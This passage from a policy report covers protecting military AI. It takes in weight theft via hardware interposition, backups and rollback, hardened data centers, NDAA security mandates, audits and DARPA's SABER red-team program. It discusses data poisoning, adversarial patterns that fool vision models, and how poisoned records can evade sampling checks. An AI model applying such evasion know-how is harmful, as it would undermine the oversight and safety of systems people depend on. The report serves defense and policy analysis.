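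Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks of this type outside what its product is meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. This position is defensible for a bank that worries about hackers or a curious administrator, but it leaves a gap for an army whose server is in a building that a hostile state might enter.

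Confidential computing has spread anyway. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18% of organizations already used it in production and another 57% were testing it. Nvidia's newer Rubin system extends encryption to a whole rack of chips, but encrypting more connections doesn't by itself stop an attack like TEE.fail, because that attack worked on data that was already encrypted. Support is also uneven. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that Google's own AI chips did not yet have it, and that a model that runs on several kinds of chips is only as secure as the weakest one.

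Engineers have suggested using stronger hardware to protect model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing a "secure weight module," a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and run the model. Outsiders could send it questions and receive answers but could not run other software on it. A proposal from the company OPAQUE would tie weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

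### Foreign and captured sites

To carry out TEE.fail, someone has to open a server and install the device. At a guarded site that requires two people to be present at all times, an attacker would need to bribe or deceive several employees. Later searches of the equipment could also reveal the device.

At a foreign site, the operator's technicians open servers every day, and their government may be able to order them to cooperate with it. RAND warned in 2024 that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations on their own soil. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) discusses which assets policymakers should allow in which countries, and under what conditions. One sensible division would be to run widely available models abroad and keep those that reveal military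 methods at home.

An enemy that captures a server can spend months dismantling it without interference. A forward unit should therefore carry only models whose loss the force can accept. It can also store the decryption key in memory that is erased when the power is cut, but this protects the weights only if the server is off before the enemy reaches it. Once a server is lost, the owner should reject its attestation key and assume that the enemy will learn what the model fails to detect. If all of a force's drones carry the same weights, the enemy can learn this about all of them by recovering one.

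### Copies and backups

Amazon's permanent data losses in the Gulf show the need to keep copies of data outside the enemy's reach. Some businesses have already responded. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that investors and analysts expected them to spread data over more locations, which would likely benefit Europe. According to CSIS, using cloud locations both inside and outside the country gave Ukraine an edge in the war.

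Sending NGA's data lake of nearly 200 terabytes would take about 44 hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Over a 100-megabit-per-second link, which a forward base might have, it would take about 185 days. The same data fits on ten 20-terabyte drives, which a courier could deliver sooner.

A force needs both automatically updated copies of its data and offline backups. Automatic copies at other locations lose very little recent work when a fire or missile destroys a building. But they also repeat an intruder's changes, often within minutes, so a deleted file disappears from every location. An offline backup is a copy on a drive that staff disconnect and lock away. Network intruders cannot reach it, but it lacks everything added since the last backup.

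Spare processors are harder to arrange than backup copies of data. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* said the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose in wartime. Repairs could also be slow. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China, which makes many of the generators and transformers data centers use, might delay deliveries. In that case, storing a few large transformers could help recovery more than storing another copy of the weights.

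### Returning to an earlier version

After a break-in, a force needs a version of its model from before the intruders arrived. At level 3 and above, RAND recommends frequently comparing systems with a "gold image," an approved copy of how the whole system should look. The copy has to be stored elsewhere, since an intruder who can alter the server could alter a gold image stored on it. Restoring a model might involve these steps:

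1. Disconnect the affected servers and save their memory and logs for investigators.
2. Estimate the earliest date on which the intruders could have changed anything.
3. Choose the last model and dataset from before that date, and check their signatures.
4. Rebuild a server from the gold image, since the old one may contain hidden software.
5. Test the model on trusted images before connecting it.
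6. Check newer data before using it to retrain.

The second step is the hardest, and it determines how long a force should keep old versions. If intruders go unnoticed for half a year, as reportedly happened at Cloud One, 30 daily backups would all date from after the break-in. Keeping 14 daily, 12 weekly and 24 monthly versions would cover two years with 50 copies. For a 50-megabyte vision model, those copies would take up only 2.5 gigabytes. Fifty full copies of a 200-terabyte archive would fill 10,000 terabytes, so staff would instead store one full copy and a record of later changes.

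An old model may also perform worse. One from last winter was not trained on the enemy's new camouflage, so commanders may have to choose between a current model they distrust and a clean one that misses more vehicles. Running both for a while and having analysts examine the differences could reduce the danger, but it would take more work.

Attackers could also exploit rollback by reinstalling an old model with a known weakness, if drones accept any model with a valid signature. Engineers usually prevent this by making devices refuse any model with a lower version number than the current one. A force then needs another way to restore an old model in an emergency, such as signing its weights again under a new version number.

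Small models on vehicles also serve as a backup when distant servers are down. The enemy may recover these models' weights from crashed drones, so commanders should plan to replace the models regularly.

### Dispersed, buried and defended sites

The Gulf strikes have led the UAE to reconsider its plan for a 5-gigawatt, 26-square-kilometer AI campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. Officials now intend to spread most of it across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. Officials are considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and additional backup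 power and cooling.

The first phase, a 1-gigawatt site costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead with some added protection. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops, and Iran's armed forces published a video in April that identified the site as a potential target. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect cost. The public evidence so far is of plans rather than finished buildings, although TRENDS Research, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, writes of a shift to "digital bunkers."

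Burying a data center protects its servers from most drones, but an enemy can still attack its power lines, its data cables and the cooling equipment on the surface. Nearly all the electricity servers use turns into heat, so a 200-megawatt underground site has to move about 200 megawatts of heat to the surface. A small military site is much easier to bury than a commercial campus because it needs less cooling and can run on its own generators for longer. This makes the reported idea of moving only the most sensitive data into mountains more practical than burying the whole project.

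Attackers have a large cost advantage. Joe Dominguez, head of the US power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. These are round numbers meant to make a point, and one cheap drone would rarely destroy a whole site. But attackers can send many. If air defenses stop 90% of drones, the chance that they stop all of a group of 20 is

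0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

At Dominguez's price, those 20 drones cost $100,000. If the defenses stop 99% of drones, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82%. Air defense therefore works best together with concrete and spare equipment, which limit the damage from drones that get through.

Dispersal also makes air defense harder. If the UAE divided its 5 gigawatts of capacity among ten equal sites, destroying one would remove only a tenth of it, but the country would have to defend ten places with the interceptors it had planned for one. All ten would still be within range of Iranian drones.

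### How secrecy and survival conflict

A force that keeps more running copies of a model is less likely to lose them all but gives thieves more places to look. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways to steal weights, and recommends keeping weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Suppose that during a war each site has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 2% chance of letting a thief copy the model. If the sites are independent, the risks are:

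| Sites that run the model | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a second site brings most of the benefit, as long as one campaign cannot destroy both. The force can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting further copies of the model and keeping the key elsewhere, since only a site that runs the model needs the key immediately. But someone must be able to deliver the key after an attack. If the only copy is in the capital and the capital is cut off, the force cannot use the backup.

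The rule that each weight enclave must be in one building causes a similar problem for training. A force could build several enclaves in different regions, but the limits on transfers would make it hard to train one model across them, and Thiergart and colleagues say this may prove infeasible. A force that follows their draft might therefore run copies of a model in many places but train it in only one, and losing that site would stop it from producing new versions.

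Isolation also delays repairs and retraining. When a supplier publishes a fix for serving software, staff at an air-gapped site have to download it elsewhere, test it, sign it and carry it in. The delay may be safe while outsiders cannot reach the flaw, but it gives someone already inside more time to exploit it. New footage also has to wait for screening, so overnight retraining like Maven's in 2022 would be very difficult under the draft standard.

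At level 5, RAND puts security so far ahead of availability that it would not let staff connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. That makes sense for a company, which could never take back a stolen model. A commander whose targeting system fails during an attack might reasonably accept some risk of theft to get it working within the hour. A force can avoid making that decision under fire by keeping its most secret models in isolated centers and giving frontline units simpler ones they are allowed to repair.

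## Rules, audits and tests of what armed forces do

RAND's security levels are recommendations that no armed force has to follow. Congress can make such measures compulsory for the US military. In December 2025, it used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defense policy, to order the Pentagon to write security rules for AI.

### What the law requires

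U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon to adopt a single AI security policy for the whole department within 180 days. The policy must address tampering with models, theft, harmful code hidden in model files, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to review how well it already protects its AI and report any gaps to Congress by August 31, 2026.

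U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a framework of physical and digital security standards, which the Pentagon must then impose on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft, counterfeit parts and dishonest insiders. It applies to training data and weights as well as code, so a company that labels drone footage would probably have to comply. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of US national security systems.

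The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but in the act itself only section 1513 names it. The difference could matter for models that soldiers make themselves, as the developers of the Fort Bragg prototype want them to do. The contract rules in section 1513 would not apply to soldiers, so protection against poisoning would depend on how broadly the Pentagon interprets the terms in section 1512.

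Section 1533 adds a common method for assessing AI models. It requires assessments only of "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A targeting model used by 40 specialists might therefore go unassessed, however dangerous its mistakes.

| Task | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI security policy for the whole Pentagon | 1512 | June 16, 2026 |
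| Update to Congress on the contractor standards | 1513 | June 16, 2026 |
| Report on the Pentagon's current practice | 1512 | August 31, 2026 |
| Contractor standards, and the contract rules that apply them | 1513 | None |
| Common method for assessing models | 1533 | June 1, 2027 |
| Assessment of major AI systems | 1533 | January 1, 2028 |

### What the Pentagon has delivered

By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the policy, the report or the update. The law does not require it to publish them, so Congress may have received them privately.

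The contractor standards could take years to finish. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, compares them with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's program for checking contractors' computer security. CMMC began with the defense act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon finished the rules only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI standards would be finished in late 2031.

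Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI standards onto existing programs such as CMMC. In Phase I of CMMC, contractors assess themselves. Phase II, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an outside organization. On July 13, the Pentagon suspended Phase II and began a review of the whole program, saying it wanted to field equipment faster and make it easier for small companies to compete (Department of War, 2026).

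Contractors must still meet the baseline standard, NIST SP 800-171, according to a Department of War contracting memo (2026). Their assessments of their own compliance may be unreliable. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general visited contractors that were already supposed to meet the standard and found that they did not consistently use strong passwords or multifactor login.

The standard's 110 requirements are also meant mainly to keep sensitive information secret. Some, such as access control, make tampering harder too, but none requires checking that labels are correct, so a labeling company could meet all 110 and still deliver poisoned images.

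### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defense act may fill some of the gaps. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, would create a central program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Staff and contractors would have to report any AI system whose performance drops badly in the field, even if they don't know the cause. This is sensible because drift and tampering can look the same at first. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before anyone used the system again.

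The House draft would also make one official accountable for the security of the Pentagon's networks. It sets a goal of security testing and deploying new AI systems within 30 days of their public release. Thirty days is enough to run a scanner for known kinds of backdoor, but probably not to investigate where a large model's training data came from.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed security standards for AI agents, a central store of incident reports and a plan for private data centers on military bases. The Senate bill would also require contractors that use AI to submit a machine-readable "AI bill of materials" before winning a contract and to report changes within 48 hours, according to PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary. If the list included datasets and starting models, the Pentagon could quickly find every system that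 used a poisoned source, which nobody could do for the image generators built from LAION-5B.

The Senate bill stalled in July, when a motion to open debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A later text dated December 8, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot program on "automated data security posture management" for AI systems. The program resembles a three-year Army pilot proposed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*. Such tools search a network for sensitive data and show who has access to it. They could reveal that a labeler's account has permission to replace whole frames, but they would not detect a false label from an account allowed to add labels.

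### What auditors and testers have found

An audit published by the inspector general in 2020 found that AI systems at several military organizations and contractors lacked some of the security controls they were supposed to have. The problems included weak passwords, networks that staff did not consistently check for unusual activity, and gaps in virus scanning and physical security. Some systems did not produce reports of user activity, which would have made it hard for investigators to work out which training records an intruder had changed. The audit did not examine the data itself, so it does not show whether anyone had tampered with it.

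A 2023 audit by the same office examined commercial cloud services used by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The cloud services had the required approvals, but the officials who authorized military systems to run on them had not reviewed all the required documents about the clouds' risks. Such an approval therefore does not establish that anyone has considered what an intruder on the control plane could do to a particular system.

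The Pentagon's operational test office also found in the early 2020s that the Pentagon's contracts with cloud companies did not let military testers attack the companies' own infrastructure, so the Pentagon had to rely largely on the companies' assurances. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, Congress told the Pentagon to plan realistic tests of commercial clouds, including their control planes. It is not publicly known whether testers ever examined the part of Cloud One that hackers reportedly reached.

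The strongest evidence comes from tests in which people tried to break into weapon systems. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities, often with simple tools. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day. Program officials had believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the results as unrealistic. Repairs were also slow. One program had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

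The weapons in those tests were not necessarily run by AI, and the tests are now old, but they still show that program officials' belief that their systems are secure is weak evidence. In 2021 GAO found that three of the five weapons contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. In 2023 it reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. Section 1513 is meant to fix both problems for AI, but it cannot until the Pentagon writes the standards.

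The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office to 46 government staff, roughly half its previous size, saying this would save money and remove duplicated work. The military services still do most of the testing, but the office reviews their plans and reports to Congress independently. That independence matters because program managers who want to field a model have little reason to look hard for embarrassing flaws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain teams that test its systems by attacking them.

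### Decades of deferred maintenance

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton heads the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, which later dealt with the Cloud One breach. He told a conference in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He said it had never treated its networks and data like a tank or an aircraft, whose readiness commanders regularly check.

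Stanton argued that AI makes old flaws more dangerous. Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities and leave minor ones for later, but AI can help an attacker combine several minor ones into a serious attack. He also said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can use before a fix exists, had grown tenfold.

A simple calculation shows why maintenance helps. Suppose an intruder needs three steps to reach a training store, and the network has ten minor flaws that would work at each step. There are

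10³ = 1,000

possible routes, too many for a person to try but not for software. If staff fix half of the flaws at each step, only 5³ = 125 routes remain, so half the repairs remove seven eighths of the routes. A single route is still enough for an attacker who finds it.

Stanton also warned against handing defense over to AI agents that nobody understands. An agent that changes a network setting could cut off an infantryman's radio during a firefight. He would not allow agents on his network unless their operators knew what the agents were doing, and he suggested testing changes on a simulated copy of the network first.

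His account is credible because he is responsible for the networks and was admitting a failure. But he gave it in a speech, offered no figures for how many systems are out of date, and was describing Pentagon networks in general, so it does not show that any particular AI data store is poorly maintained.

### Attacking battlefield AI to test it

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a program called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a team that tests whether attackers can break into a military AI system's computers and whether they can fool its model. Ordinary security testers look for ways into a computer and may never consider whether a sticker could fool its camera. The SABER team is supposed to attack AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles that the military expects to field within a few years. Its methods include physical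 changes to a scene, inputs designed to fool a model, hacking and electronic warfare.

SABER fills a gap left by TrojAI, which did not attack complete weapons in the field. A SABER trial could measure whether a painted pattern still hides a vehicle at long range, in rain or from the side. It could also show whether the crew notices that something is wrong and can continue the mission.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It has a good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy, but it could still publish how many systems the team tested and how many the team defeated.

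Data poisoning is harder to test in this way. The team would need permission to alter training data, then wait for developers to train and deploy the next model. Starting with a finished drone would avoid these steps, but the team might find a weakness without learning whether an outsider could have planted it.

### Rules in Britain, NATO and China

Britain has given more specific public advice on provenance, but much of it is voluntary. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to record the web address and time when they obtain public training data. The code explains that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and that these records let them check whether they used a source later found to be poisoned. Developers should also publish hashes of the model components they share. The code is for developers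 in general, while the Ministry of Defence has a directive for its own projects, JSP 936 (2024), which requires defense organizations to name a senior officer responsible for their AI.

In 2021, NATO members agreed on principles for military AI that include traceability and reliability, and said they would protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. NATO's strategy calls for security certification and audits that stress-test AI, but leaves most of the detail to its members. Differences between members' rules have mattered more since 2025, when NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System. If 32 countries can contribute data to a shared system, how far they can trust that system may depend on the country with the weakest records.

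China has published numerical rules for the data used to train commercial AI. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued requirements for generative AI services open to the public, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, developers must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training records by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

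These limits would catch a source full of banned political content but not a careful poisoner. If 250 of 5 million records are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 4,000 includes even one is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Even if the reviewers recognized the poison, the dataset would pass, because the rule allows up to 160 bad records in the sample. The rules do not cover the Chinese military, whose requirements are mostly secret.

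| | Who has to comply | Provenance | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 1513 | AI contractors, once the Pentagon writes the rules | Part of supply chain risk | Named, with data poisoning |
| Britain, 2025 code | Nobody; the code is voluntary | Source and time of public data | Hashes of shared components |
| NATO, 2021 strategy | Members, through their own rules | General principle of traceability | General commitment to prevent sabotage |
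| China, 2024 requirements | Public generative AI services | Records of sources | Limits on harmful content |

The American rules could become the strongest of these because the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company that ignores them. For now, developers will learn more about what to write in a provenance log from the British code or the 2025 guidance by the NSA and its allies.

### The dispute over speed

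Many officials in the Trump administration regard delay itself as a military danger. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.) The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board to remove obstacles to adopting AI. In June, President Trump signed an order on AI and cyber defense that rejected licensing for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

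Good arguments support this position. Developers replace language models within months, so a long review can leave troops with an outdated one while an opponent uses the latest. Certification also costs money that a small drone company may not have, and if the company gives up on military work, the Pentagon loses its product. Congress accepted part of the argument in section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of security.

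Supporters of stricter rules reply that insecure systems also cause delays, such as the freeze on updates after the Cloud One breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that governments do not have to choose between innovation and security. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favor speed, and they urge Congress to check that the department's cost-benefit analysis gives serious weight to tampering.

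The two sides may be closer on security than on other limits to military AI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment concerns models that do not behave as intended, so it is only indirect evidence that he would accept a greater risk of sabotage. The suspension of CMMC's Phase II is more direct evidence, because it removed a security check to save time and money.

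How much a rule slows adoption depends on what it requires. Suppose outside assessors need 60 days to approve each version of a model. A language model that stays in service for a year would lose about a sixth of its useful life, and a vehicle detector that developers retrain every month would always be out of date before it was approved. Assessors could instead examine the training process once a year, including the data store's permissions, its logs and the protection of its signing keys. Each new version would then need only automated checks and a test on trusted images. This would cut the delay from months to hours, though poisoned footage could still get through.

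There is little public data on how many days existing requirements add or how many intrusions they prevent. The harm from a delay is also easier to see than the benefit of a security rule, because a commander knows when a model arrives late but may never find out that a rule stopped somebody from altering it.

### What audits miss

The inspector general and GAO can examine classified programs but have to withhold much of what they find, so public audits contain the least information about the most important systems. GAO's 2018 report, for example, did not name the weapons that testers had broken into. Outsiders therefore know more about the security of cloud systems that handle payroll and of contractors' passwords than about the classified networks that run Maven, which could be more secure or less secure.

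Most audits also check whether a control exists. An auditor can confirm that a dataset has a valid signature and a complete log without learning whether the signer looked at the data. Attack tests are more informative, but they usually last days or weeks and involve few people. The draft standard for level 5 security assumes an attack by 1,000 experts working for years, so a test in which a system withstands a small team for two weeks shows only that the system is not easy to break into.

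Auditors could test data controls more directly by adding, with the owner's permission, 200 harmless false labels to a copy of a training store and counting how many the usual checks find. If the checks found 30, their detection rate for this kind of error would be 15%. A list of completed controls does not show that rate, though the result would not apply to a cleverer attacker.
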